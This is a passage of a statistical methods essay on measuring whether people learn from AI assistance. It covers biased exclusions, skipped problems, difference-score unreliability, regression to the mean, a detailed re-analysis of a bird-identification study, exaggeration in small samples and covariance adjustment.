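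This experiment had no pre-test, and the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. Random assignment makes groups similar on average, but uneven exclusions can make them differ again. If the excluded people in both groups would have solved 30% of the test problems, including them would shrink the gap from 16 points to between 5 and 6. The gap would disappear only if they would have solved almost none of the problems.

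The second experiment, with 667 people, began with a pre-test of three problems, so the researchers could exclude people based on their ability before anyone used the AI. The control group also got a sidebar with worked solutions to the pre-test problems. Everyone had already seen those solutions, so the sidebar added no new information, but its removal before the test meant that both groups now lost something from their screens. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77% (*d* = −0.19, p = 0.020).

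The pre-test makes it much less likely that the result came from excluding weaker people from one group only. When the researchers kept only people who had solved all three pre-test problems, about 140 in each group, the results were 78% in one group and 85% in the other. The sidebar makes it less likely that people did worse merely because the screen layout changed. But losing three worked solutions is a much smaller loss than losing an assistant that can solve every problem.

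The effect was less than half as large in the second experiment, but the two improvements may not account for the difference. The researchers also shuffled the order of problems of similar difficulty, showed everyone worked solutions, and encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time. That last change would tend to widen the gap. With samples of this size, two estimates of the same effect would differ by at least this much about one time in ten by chance.

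The third experiment replaced fractions with reading comprehension. Of 201 people, 168 passed an attention check and answered the pre-test question correctly. They then answered five multiple-choice questions about short texts with either the AI or a sidebar of reading tips, followed by three more with neither. The AI group got 76% right and the control group 89% (*d* = −0.42, 95% confidence interval −0.73 to −0.11). The problem therefore extends beyond arithmetic, but the interval is too wide to show whether the effect is larger for reading than for fractions.

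Together, the experiments are good evidence that people did worse after working with this AI than after working alone, but weaker evidence that the AI damaged anyone's ability, because the control group had more practice at solving problems unaided. The AI group's ability may not have changed while the control group's improved. A third group that went straight to the test problems could have shown which happened. The fraction pre-test can't replace that group, because most of the test problems were harder than the pre-test problems. One of the three test problems was also an exact repeat from the practice phase, so some people in the control group may have remembered working it out.

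In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly used the AI to get answers directly. They did worst on the test and skipped the most problems, while people who had used it for hints did about as well as the control group. These groups didn't differ significantly on the pre-test, but it had only three easy problems, which can't detect much of a difference. Someone who wants to finish quickly will ask for answers and skip hard problems, so the comparison can't show that the answer-seekers would have done better if they had asked for hints. To test that, researchers would have to assign people to an AI that gives only hints.

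### Sudden removal and skipped problems

Taking the AI away can lower scores for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. People have to change how they work, and they may be annoyed or need a few problems to get going again. Liu and colleagues told participants at the start that the AI wouldn't be available for some problems, but gave no warning when they removed it.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) shows how quickly scores can change after a disruption. People made an initial decision alone and a final one after seeing AI advice. Partway through, the advice suddenly got worse. The share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five trials, then recovered to 33% over the five after that. Their initial decisions changed little, so the fall came from how they handled the advice. The experiment made the AI worse rather than removing it, but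 the results are a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from the first few answers after a sudden change.

Liu and colleagues had only three test problems, too few to show whether people were recovering from the removal of the AI. On a longer test, a gap due to disruption should shrink from one question to the next, while a gap in knowledge should persist. Researchers could also announce the removal, allow a break, and start with a few questions that don't count. Or they could give one group AI help on an unrelated task before the same test. If people who had help with reading then do worse on fractions, disruption or lower motivation is the likelier explanation, because the reading problems couldn't have taught them fractions anyway.

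The skip rates suggest that motivation did play a part. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the test problems and the control group skipped 11%. In the reading experiment, the rates were 8% and 1%. In the second experiment, among people who had solved all three pre-test problems, the rates were 7% and 5%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Skipped problems counted as wrong, so some of the gap in solve rates reflects giving up. In the first experiment, the AI group's skip rate was 9 percentage points higher and its solve rate was 16 points lower. Even if the group would have solved all the extra problems it skipped, a gap of 7 points would remain. In the reading experiment, the same calculation reduces the gap from 13 points to 6. People usually skip problems they find hard, so giving up probably accounts for less than 9 points of the first gap and less than 7 points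 of the second.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take. That is plausible, but they also told participants that payment didn't depend on getting problems right, so someone who had just watched an AI do the work had little reason to do the next problem by hand. Cruces and colleagues paid people for performance and found no deficit after they removed the AI. Their task, assistant and test also differed, so payment may not explain the different result. A study could test whether payment matters by paying half of each group for correct answers on the unassisted test.

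### Giving people a chance to learn

A study may find no learning because it gave people no good way to learn. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Like Ana and Ben at first, many of these people would have scored higher by copying the AI. Researchers call it *synergy* when the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

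Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment on identifying birds in which people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

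Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these results are so discouraging partly because people rarely had a chance to learn. The paper is the published version of the re-analysis described in the first section. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, and none of those 10 randomly assigned some people to get it and others not. The table shows the estimated synergy in standard deviations, where a negative figure means that the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

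| Conditions | Results | Estimated synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The pattern makes sense because an explanation can make a wrong suggestion more convincing, and someone who never finds out the right answer can't learn which explanations to distrust. But in the table, only the estimate for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. The estimated difference between studies with and without feedback is 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. Among conditions with explanations, the difference is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94.

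The 98 results with feedback also come from very few studies. Two studies supply more than half of the results in the list that Berger and colleagues give in their supplement. Studies with feedback may also have differed from the others in their tasks or participants. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted, one at a time, for the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered. They still describe the results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Synergy also measures assisted performance, so it can't show whether people learned the task.

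People can learn some things without outcome feedback. The novices who judged blood cells weren't told the right answers while they practised with the AI, yet one group became better calibrated by watching its probabilities. When an AI is right 94% of the time, seeing its answer is almost as informative as seeing the correct one. But without feedback, people can't easily learn where the AI goes wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people distinguished more sharply between helpful and unhelpful assistants when they got feedback after each conversation than in an otherwise identical experiment without it.

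*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received AI recommendations without feedback and, on average, showed no sign of learning over the rounds. It sensibly proposes further experiments in response, with feedback about the right answer, about the AI's accuracy, or about both the person's own judgement and the AI's. Each kind of feedback would let people learn something different, and feedback about the AI's accuracy alone would let them learn only about the AI.

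Before concluding that people can't learn from an AI, researchers should check that somebody could have learned the task in the time available and that the test would have detected the learning. The most direct way is to add a group that gets good teaching without AI, such as a short lesson with worked examples and feedback. If that group improves and the AI group doesn't, the AI probably teaches poorly in that setting. If neither group improves, the task may be too hard, the practice too short or the test too crude, and the study provides little evidence about whether people can learn from the AI.

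## Why difference scores mislead in small samples

Subtracting one test score from another can mislead researchers even when the tests are well matched and the control group is sensible. Each score contains some luck, and the subtraction doesn't remove it. When the tests are short, luck can account for most of the variation in people's difference scores.

### How chance errors add up

A trainee's pre-test score, *X*, has two parts. One is *T₁*, the score she would average over many equivalent tests. The other is an error, *E₁*, which depends on which questions came up and how well she guessed. Her post-test score, *Y*, is *T₂* + *E₂* in the same way, so her difference score is

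D = Y − X = (T₂ − T₁) + (E₂ − E₁)

The first bracket is her learning. If she has learned nothing, it is zero and her difference score is all error. The usefulness of *D* therefore depends on how large the true gains are compared with the errors (course notes, *Critique of Difference Scores*).

The errors don't cancel, because bad luck on the pre-test raises *D* just as good luck on the post-test does. If the luck on one test is unrelated to the luck on the other, the variances add:

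Var(E₂ − E₁) = Var(E₁) + Var(E₂)

If someone gets 55% of questions right in the long run, their score on an eight-question test, as in the earlier example, has a standard deviation of about 1.4 questions from chance alone, or a variance of 1.98. The difference between their scores on two such tests has a variance of 3.96 and a standard deviation of 2.0 questions.

If 100 people like this took both tests and learned nothing in between, about 23 would gain two or more questions, about 23 would lose two or more, and only about 20 would get the same score twice. The 23 who gained might look like fast learners to a manager, but their gains would be due to chance.

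### The reliability of a difference score

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. To find it for difference scores, let both tests have a variance of 1, reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂, and a correlation of *r* with each other. The variance from error is (1 − ρ₁) + (1 − ρ₂), and the total variance of the difference is 2 − 2r. Therefore

reliability of D = 1 − (2 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)/(2 − 2r) = (average test reliability − r)/(1 − r)

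If two tests have equal variances, an average reliability of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.6, the difference between their scores has a reliability of (0.7 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25. This means 75% of the variance in the difference scores is measurement error, compared with an average of 30% for the tests themselves.

| Correlation between the tests | Reliability of D if the tests' reliability is 0.7 | Reliability of D if the tests' reliability is 0.9 |
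|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.67 |

A high correlation between the two tests makes difference scores less reliable, because it means that people who knew more than the others at the start mostly still knew more at the end. Subtracting the scores removes these lasting differences in knowledge, which were most of the signal, and keeps the errors from both tests.

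Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, argues that careful studies are especially prone to this. They use stable tests, give them close together and look for modest changes, all of which push the correlation between the tests up towards their reliability. Mohiyeddini adds that most published evaluations report neither this correlation nor the tests' reliability, so readers can't use the formula. Yet according to Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2026), in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained From Nested Data*, professional standards for educational and psychological testing require researchers who interpret difference scores to report their reliability.

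### Why low scorers seem to gain the most

People with unusually high or low scores on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next. This is *regression to the mean*, and it happens because an extreme score is usually partly luck, which people can't expect to have twice. If nobody learns, a person's expected post-test score is

average + reliability × (pre-test score − average)

Suppose the average on an eight-question test is 4.4 and the reliability is 0.4. Someone who got 7 right can expect about 5.4 next time, and someone who got 2 right can expect about 3.4. Their expected difference scores are −1.6 and +1.4, although neither has learned or forgotten anything.

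Initial scores and gains therefore correlate negatively even without learning. If scores on the two tests are equally spread out, this correlation is −√((1 − *r*)/2), where *r* is the correlation between the two tests. With *r* = 0.6 it is −0.45. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) note in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* that it is −1/√2, or about −0.71, when the scores are unrelated. Readers can check this by generating random "before" and "after" scores for 50 people. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* recommends this demonstration to brain stimulation researchers.

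Medical researchers have made this mistake. Chiolero and colleagues describe many trials of blood pressure drugs in which patients with the highest initial readings improved most, and researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent for them. The pattern disappeared in more appropriate analyses. Researchers studying AI advice could just as easily conclude that the AI teaches weak learners the most. Before accepting that conclusion, readers should check whether weak learners in the control group gained as much. Researchers can also divide people by something other than their pre-test scores, such as education, which Cruces and colleagues used.

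Regression to the mean can also distort comparisons between groups. Even with random assignment, small groups often start at different levels by chance. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) considers a treated group that happens to start lower. Comparing gains then makes the treatment look better than it is, and comparing only final scores makes it look worse. The paper recommends covariance adjustment, which the next section explains.

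### A bird-identification study with 94 people

Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured learning as the difference between two eight-image tests. Their AI was a small image classifier that is long out of date, but researchers still cite the study, including in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). Schemmer and colleagues published enough detail for readers to check most of the arithmetic.

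The researchers recruited 100 people online and showed them one photo of each of four species of black bird. Everyone took a test with eight photos, classified 16 more photos with AI suggestions, and then took another eight-photo test. For each of the 16 photos, people answered on their own, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose these photos so that the AI was wrong on half of them, and they never told people the right answers. One group saw only the suggestions, while the other also saw example photos of the species the AI had named and of a similar-looking species.

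| | Suggestions only | Suggestions and example photos |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 48 | 46 |
| Average pre-test score, out of 8 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| Average difference score | −0.19 | 0.63 |
| Standard deviation of difference scores | 1.89 | 1.90 |
| 95% interval for the average difference score | −0.74 to 0.36 | 0.07 to 1.19 |

The groups' average difference scores are 0.82 images apart. The standard error is 1.9 × √(1/48 + 1/46) = 0.39, and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 0.04 to 1.6 images. On an eight-image test, that is 0.5 to 20 percentage points, so the example photos may have had almost no effect on learning or a large one.

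Schemmer and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for this comparison. They say they corrected for multiple comparisons, but 0.04 is the uncorrected value for their test statistic. Correcting for even two comparisons would double it to 0.08.

If the effect is real, it isn't clear what taught people to identify the birds. The example photos came from a data set with correct species labels, so their labels were right even when the AI's suggestion was wrong. People who saw the photos also spent longer on the study, about 12.6 minutes compared with 9 minutes in the other group. A page of labelled photos might have worked as well as the AI.

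#### The individual scores

People got about 55% of the pre-test photos right, so chance alone would give their difference scores a standard deviation of about 2.0 photos. The observed standard deviation was 1.9. Someone who improved by two photos may have learned something, but chance would often produce the same result.

This calculation assumes that each person found all the photos equally hard. If they didn't, luck matters less. Someone who recognises half the photos 95% of the time and the other half 15% of the time also averages 55%, but chance would give the difference scores a standard deviation of only 1.2. If everyone were like that, more than half of the variation in the study could be real. Schemmer and colleagues don't report the reliability of the tests or the correlation between them, so readers can't tell how much of the variation was real.

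#### Leaving people out

Schemmer and colleagues excluded six people. One, in the suggestions-only group, had failed a check. Another, in the example-photo group, got five fewer photos right on the post-test than on the pre-test. They treated this change as an outlier because it was more than two standard deviations from the mean. The other four had got no photos right on the pre-test. Given the group sizes, three of those four must have been in the example-photo group.

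A loss of five images could easily happen by chance on a test like this. Among people with a true success rate of 55% who learn nothing, about one in 100 would lose five or more, and the study had 100 people. A cut-off of two standard deviations removes about 5% of ordinary scores from a bell-shaped distribution. Putting this person back lowers the gap between the groups from 0.82 to 0.70 images and raises the p-value to about 0.09.

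Leaving out the five people who scored zero on the pre-test probably weakened the result. Someone who guesses among four species gets two out of eight right on average, so these people would probably have improved without learning anything. Most of them were in the example-photo group. If each had got two right on the post-test, including all five would give a p-value of about 0.06.

The result depends on what the researchers decided about one person, though this doesn't show that they chose their exclusions to get a significant result. Exclusions based on the pre-test, like those in the second fractions experiment, are less risky than exclusions based on gains. It's safest to set the exclusion rules before collecting data and to report the results with and without the excluded people.

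#### Initial knowledge and learning

Schemmer and colleagues then fitted a *structural equation model*, a set of linked regressions, to see how the example photos, initial knowledge, learning and use of the AI's advice were related. They write that initial knowledge had a significant positive effect on learning, but their figure shows three coefficients for initial knowledge (−0.5, 0.08 and −0.01), and only the first two are significant.

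The coefficient of −0.5 must be for learning, because the other two outcomes are proportions between 0 and 1, and a fall of 0.5 for every extra photo right on the pre-test would be impossibly steep. The group averages also support this. The example-photo group scored 0.28 images lower on the pre-test, so adjusting for initial knowledge with a coefficient of −0.5 reduces the gap between the groups from 0.82 to 0.82 − 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.68, which matches the effect of the example photos on learning shown in the figure. A coefficient of +0.5 would have given 0.96.

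People who started with higher scores gained less, by about half a photo for each extra photo they had got right. Regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern even if nobody had learned anything. The published t-tests imply that pre-test scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7 photos, and chance alone would produce 1.4. If all the photos were equally hard, that suggests a reliability a little under 0.4, and so an expected coefficient of about −0.6 without any learning.

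Chiolero and colleagues describe a correction for this, known as Blomqvist's method. If *b* is the observed coefficient and *k* is the share of the pre-test variance that comes from error, the corrected coefficient is (b + k)/(1 − k). For *b* = −0.5, the answer depends on how reliable the pre-test was:

| Reliability of the pre-test (1 − k) | Corrected coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
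| 0.6 | −0.17 |

These reliabilities are all plausible for an eight-question test, so we can't tell from the study whether people who knew more at the start learned more, less or the same amount.

#### From learning to reliance

Schemmer and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether learning helps people judge when to follow the AI. They calculated how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the AI was wrong, and how often people who were initially wrong switched when the AI was right. In their model, people with higher learning scores were better at rejecting wrong advice (a coefficient of 0.05) but no better at accepting right advice. They conclude that learning improves how well people judge when to rely on themselves.

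That conclusion needs more than the model can provide. If *X* is the pre-test score and *Y* the post-test score, the part of the model that predicts the rejection of wrong advice is

0.05 × (Y − X) + 0.08 × X = 0.05 × Y + 0.03 × X

The right-hand side has no difference score in it. It means only that people with higher scores, especially on the post-test, were better at rejecting wrong advice, as we'd expect of people who know birds well. Some of them may have learned during the study, but others may have already known the birds and had bad luck on the pre-test. Both groups would have high difference scores and be good at rejecting wrong advice.

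When Schemmer and colleagues analysed the groups separately, the coefficient was 0.08 in the suggestions-only group, which had no average gain, and 0.04 in the example-photo group, where it wasn't significant. The difference may be due to chance, but it weakens the case that learning was responsible.

The measures of reliance are also noisy. The AI was wrong on eight photos, and people were initially right on perhaps half of those, so each person's score for rejecting wrong advice depends on about four decisions. Some people never had a chance to switch from a wrong answer to right advice, and the researchers gave them their group's average score. Before the modelling, the correlation between learning and rejecting wrong advice was only 0.18 (p = 0.07). Schemmer and colleagues describe the model's fit as excellent, but they list one of its four measures of fit as 4.06, when it should be below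 0.08. This may be a misprint.

Knowledge probably helps people reject wrong advice. To show that learning during the work helps, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to better teaching and then measure how they respond to advice on new cases. Here the example photos were randomly assigned, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how they handled right or wrong advice.

### Why small studies exaggerate

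In a small study, only large estimates reach significance, so when the true effect is small, any significant estimate must be too large. With 47 people per group, the standard error of the difference between groups is about √(2/47) = 0.21 standard deviations. The difference has to be about twice that, 0.41 standard deviations, to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true effect is 0.2, the estimate will be significant only when chance has made it at least twice as large as the true effect.

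About 16% of such studies will reach significance, and their estimates will average about 0.5, or two and a half times the true effect. If journals publish only those results, readers will believe that the effect is moderately large. The effect in the bird study was 0.43 standard deviations, barely above the minimum needed for significance. The effect may still be real, but a small estimate could not have reached significance in a study of this size.

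The problem is worse in smaller studies. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) gives an example with a true effect of 0.2 and 33 people per group, where an estimate must be nearly 0.5 to be significant. Gelman and Carlin (2014) call the average overestimate the *exaggeration ratio* and calculate how often a significant result has the wrong sign. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes one of their examples, in which a study had only a 6% chance of a significant result. Its exaggeration ratio was 9.7, and 24% of significant results would have had the wrong sign.

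*Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* considers a true effect of 0.2 with a 10% chance of reaching significance, where the exaggeration ratio is about 3.5. The ratio is 1.4 even when all results are included, because the calculation ignores signs and so counts negative estimates as positive. Selecting significant results therefore causes much of the exaggeration, but not all of it.

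Gelman no longer seems to favor these calculations either. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, quotes him as saying that their value is mainly rhetorical and that he wouldn't use them in practice, although the 2014 paper recommended them both before and after data collection. One difficulty is that the ratio depends on a guess about the true effect, whereas the 0.41 threshold doesn't. Readers can therefore always calculate the smallest effect that could have been significant in a study and ask whether an effect that large is believable.

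Confidence intervals only partly solve the problem. According to *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020), when a study had less than a 50% chance of reaching significance, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. If we read about the bird study only because its result was significant, even the wide interval of 0.04 to 1.6 images may be too optimistic.

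Exaggerated results also make later studies fail. The *Practical Guide* describes a drug trial that planned for 500 patients based on an inflated early result. The true effect was so small that 500 patients were far too few. The trial found nothing, and people concluded that the early result had failed to replicate. The same could happen to a useful way of teaching with AI.

### When the gain isn't significant

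The suggestions-only group in the bird study had an average difference score of −0.19, which wasn't significantly different from zero. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people in this group could hardly have learned anything from the AI, and say that their experiment confirms this. Their argument is reasonable, because the AI was wrong half the time and nobody told people the right answers. But the test result adds little support, because the interval runs from −0.74 to 0.36 images, which is consistent with an average gain of 4 or 5 percentage points as well as a loss of 9.

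An average can also hide people who did learn. If 12 people in a group of 48 learn enough to gain two images each and the other 36 learn nothing, the true average gain is half an image. With tests this short, the study would miss that gain about two times in three. If 12 of the other 36 instead learned the AI's mistakes and lost two images each, the true average would be zero, and adding participants would not make it significant.

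Researchers can't identify these learners from individual scores, because about 23% of people who learn nothing also gain two or more images. They would need longer tests, or several tests of each person, to tell the two groups apart. To show that an effect is too small to matter, researchers have to state in advance the smallest effect that would matter and then show that the whole interval is below it.

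It's also a mistake to compare p-values between groups. In the bird study, one group's gain was significant and the other's wasn't, but this alone doesn't show that the groups differed. If one group gains 0.6 images and another gains 0.4, each with a standard error of 0.28, only the first gain is significant, even though the gains differ by only 0.2 images. Schemmer and colleagues did compare the groups directly, which is the right way to test whether they differed.

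### The dispute over gain scores

Psychologists have argued about difference scores, often called gain scores, for more than half a century. Cronbach and Furby (1970) wrote the classic criticism, *How We Should Measure "Change"*. They objected that gains are systematically related to errors in the tests, and that choosing people by raw gains favours those who started low. They advised researchers to frame their questions so that they don't need gain scores. For example, to compare two randomly assigned groups, researchers can compare post-test scores and adjust for the pre-test.

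But for a single group tested twice, Cronbach and Furby considered the difference between the two averages the best available estimate of the average true gain. Chance errors largely cancel in a group's average gain, as they do in its average score on a single test, but practice effects and differences in difficulty between the tests don't.

Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, argued that unreliable difference scores need not weaken a comparison between treatment groups. For example, if an AI teaches everyone to recognize exactly one extra bird, their true gains don't differ, so the difference scores have zero reliability. Yet an equal gain for everyone is the easiest kind to detect in a group average. *Beyond classical metrics*, an article on psychophysiological measures, also notes that even a perfect measure has low or undefined reliability when everyone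 changes by the same amount.

Humphreys and Drasgow (1989), in *Paradoxes, contradictions, and illusions*, disagreed, arguing that a powerful comparison does require a reliable measure and that imprecise language caused the apparent contradiction. Much of the dispute disappears once we separate the two ways reliability can rise. The table shows the chance of detecting a true difference of one image (out of eight) between two groups of 47.

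| | Reliability of D | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 questions, everyone in a group changes equally | 0 | 67% |
| 8 questions, true changes have a standard deviation of 1 image | 0.20 | 57% |
| 32 questions, the same variation in true changes | 0.50 | 93% |

When people differ more in how much they learn, reliability rises but the group difference becomes harder to detect. Longer tests reduce error, which raises reliability and makes the group difference easier to detect. (The calculation treats one image out of eight as four questions out of 32.) Low reliability alone therefore doesn't show that a group comparison is bad, but the measurement error behind it can still make the comparison less sensitive. *Memory retention following acoustic stimulation in slow-wave sleep* analysed studies that measured how many word pairs people remembered before and after sleep, and found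 that the difference scores weren't a reliable measure of retention. The low reliability reduced the studies' power and made standardised effects look smaller than they were.

*Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (1996) challenged the claim that individual gains must be unreliable. The textbook formula worked through above assumes that scores are equally spread out before and after. Williams and Zimmerman show that equal spread gives the lowest reliability when both tests are equally reliable. Teaching often changes the spread, because most people know little at first and then some learn much more than others. If both tests have a reliability of 0.7 and their scores correlate at 0.6, but post-test scores have twice the standard deviation of pre-test scores, the reliability of the difference rises from 0.25 to 0.42.

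Williams and Zimmerman also object to textbook tables that change the tests' reliability while keeping the correlation between scores fixed. More reliable tests also raise that correlation, because measurement error weakens it. They suggest fixing the correlation between people's true scores instead. If that correlation is 0.2, improving both tests from a reliability of 0.30 to 0.75 raises the reliability of the difference from 0.25 to 0.70. The errors on two tests taken close together may also be related. Someone who is tired during both will lose marks on both, and subtraction removes some of that error.

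They accept that many gain scores are unreliable, and don't claim that most are reliable. Mohiyeddini, who wants evaluators to stop relying on difference scores, accepts that they can be reliable when the tests are good and people's true changes vary a lot. Researchers can find out whether difference scores are reliable in a given study by reporting the reliability of both tests, the correlation between them and the spread of scores on each.

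Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues recently found reliable individual gains in data from 1,517 students who answered the same 25 questions before and after a statewide programme. The reliability of individual difference scores was 0.88. The questions had four-point rating scales, which usually carry more information than right-or-wrong answers, and students' true scores before and after had a correlation of only 0.59, so they had changed by quite different amounts. The 0.88 also reflects only errors that come from the choice of questions. If a student had a bad day, the effect on their score would count as real change.

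The average gains of the 32 school districts were much less reliable, at 0.38. Many districts had only a few teachers, and some teachers had only a few students in the data, so a district's average depended heavily on who took part. When the researchers ignored how students were grouped by teacher, the reliability estimate rose to a misleading 0.72. A company that ranks its offices by how much their staff have learned from an AI could also overestimate how reliable the office averages are, even if its test measures each employee well.

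## Better ways to estimate learning from few people

Researchers who can't recruit more people can still choose how to analyse the scores they have. The choice matters most when the tests are short, because subtracting one short test's score from another's adds noise that other methods avoid.

### Three analyses of the same twelve people

Suppose researchers randomly assign 12 trainees to practise with or without an AI, and everyone takes an eight-question test before and after. These invented scores are in the same trainee order for both tests, so the first trainee in the AI group scored 2 before practice and 5 after.

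| | Pre-test | Post-test | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 5, 7, 4, 7, 6, 7 | 4 and 6 |
| Control group | 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 5, 3, 4, 7, 5, 6 | 5 and 5 |

On the post-test alone, the AI group is one question ahead. Difference scores put the effect of the AI at two questions, because the AI group gained two on average and the control group gained none. The third option is *covariance adjustment* (ANCOVA), which Clifton and Clifton write as

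post-test = a + b × pre-test + c × group

Here "group" is 1 for the AI group and 0 for the control group, so *c* is the estimated effect of the AI. The slope *b* is how many more post-test questions people get right, within each group, for each extra question they got right on the pre-test. In these data *b* is 0.35. The AI group started one question behind, so if the AI had no effect, we would expect it to finish 0.35 questions behind. It finished one question ahead, so *c* is 1 + 0.35 = 1.35.

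| | Estimated effect of the AI | Standard error | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-test only | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.73 to 2.73 | 0.23 |
| Difference scores | 2.00 | 0.89 | 0.01 to 3.99 | 0.049 |
| Covariance adjustment | 1.35 | 0.81 | −0.49 to 3.19 | 0.13 |

Only the difference scores give a significant result, even though they have the largest standard error. The AI group happened to start lower, and subtracting the starting scores counts closing that entire gap as an effect of the AI. Based on the slope, about two-thirds of the gap would have closed without the AI.

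Covariance adjustment estimates *b* from the data, whereas ignoring the pre-test fixes *b* at 0 and subtracting it fixes *b* at 1. Researchers can still report gains, because Clifton and Clifton show that using the difference score as the outcome and adjusting for the pre-test gives exactly the same *c* and interval.

How much each method helps depends on *r*, the correlation between pre-test and post-test scores. If both tests have a variance of 1, the error variance is 1 for post-test scores and 2 − 2*r* for difference scores. With covariance adjustment, the error variance is 1 − *r*², because the pre-test accounts for a share *r*² of the variation in post-test scores.

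| | Error variance | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-test only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference scores | 2(1 − r) | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Covariance adjustment | 1 − r² | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

When *r* is below 0.5, subtracting the pre-test is worse than ignoring it. Covariance adjustment is never worse than subtraction in this table, because the gap between them is (1 − r)², which can't be negative. Adjustment does lose a little precision because its slope has to be estimated. For the 12 trainees, with a correlation of only 0.37 and very unequal starting points, adjustment gave a slightly larger standard error than the post-test alone, but it removed the distortion caused by the AI group's low start.

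Scores on short tests taken before and after usually have low correlations. If the errors on two equally reliable tests are unrelated, the tests can't correlate more strongly than their reliability, which may be only about 0.4 for eight questions. Longer questionnaires have somewhat higher correlations. In *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019) collected 464 correlations between patients' ratings of their health before and after treatment, from 20 trials. The average was 0.50. At that value, subtracting the first score from the second doesn't reduce the number of people needed, but adjusting for the first score reduces it by 25%. One of the trials, on shoulder pain, needed 34 people per group with adjustment and 45 without it.

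The 0.5 threshold for *r* applies when the two tests have equal spread. More generally, subtraction helps only if the slope *b* is above 0.5. *The Ancova model for comparing two groups* (Schwarz, 2025) gives a made-up example with five people per group. The two measures correlate at 0.86, but the first is so much more spread out that the slope is only 0.48. Covariance adjustment gives p = 0.011, difference scores give 0.099, and the second measure alone gives 0.109. In the bird-identification study the slope was about 0.5, so subtracting the pre-test made that comparison no more precise.

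There is little dispute that randomised studies should use covariance adjustment. *Statistical analysis of two arm randomized pre-post designs with one post-treatment measurement* compares six unbiased methods and finds covariance adjustment tied for most efficient. Researchers should still commit to it before they see the data, since running three analyses would give them three chances of a significant result.

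### When adjustment misleads

Covariance adjustment assumes that a gap between groups on the pre-test is due to chance and will partly disappear by the post-test. That is reasonable after random assignment but often wrong for groups that already existed. *Change Score Analysis versus ANCOVA in Pretest/Posttest Designs* (Mary, Berger and colleagues) describes a hypothetical course in which women average 70 on both tests and men average 30 on both, so neither group has improved. Within each group, the slope relating post-test scores to pre-test scores is 0.5, so the adjustment predicts that the 40-point gap will shrink to 20. When the gap stays at 40, the extra 20 points look like a benefit of the course for women.

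A noisy pre-test can produce the same false result in a study of AI. Suppose an experienced team adopts an AI system, a team of beginners doesn't, and nobody learns anything. The slope relating post-test to pre-test scores then equals the test's reliability. If the reliability is 0.4 and the experienced team is truly two questions better, adjusting for pre-test scores removes only 0.8 questions of that gap, and the remaining 1.2 looks like learning from the AI.

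Recruiting more people makes this problem worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong answer. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) simulated the general problem of adjusting for noisy measurements and found false-positive rates that in some cases approached 100%.

Researchers disagree about whether difference scores are the solution. Overall's *Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve* describes simulations of pre-existing groups in which difference scores kept false positives under control and covariance adjustment did not. Checking first that the groups didn't differ significantly on the pre-test gave no protection. But Tennant, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Analyses of ‘change scores’ do not estimate causal effects in observational data*, argue that researchers without random assignment should avoid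 difference scores too, because the estimated effect can have the wrong sign.

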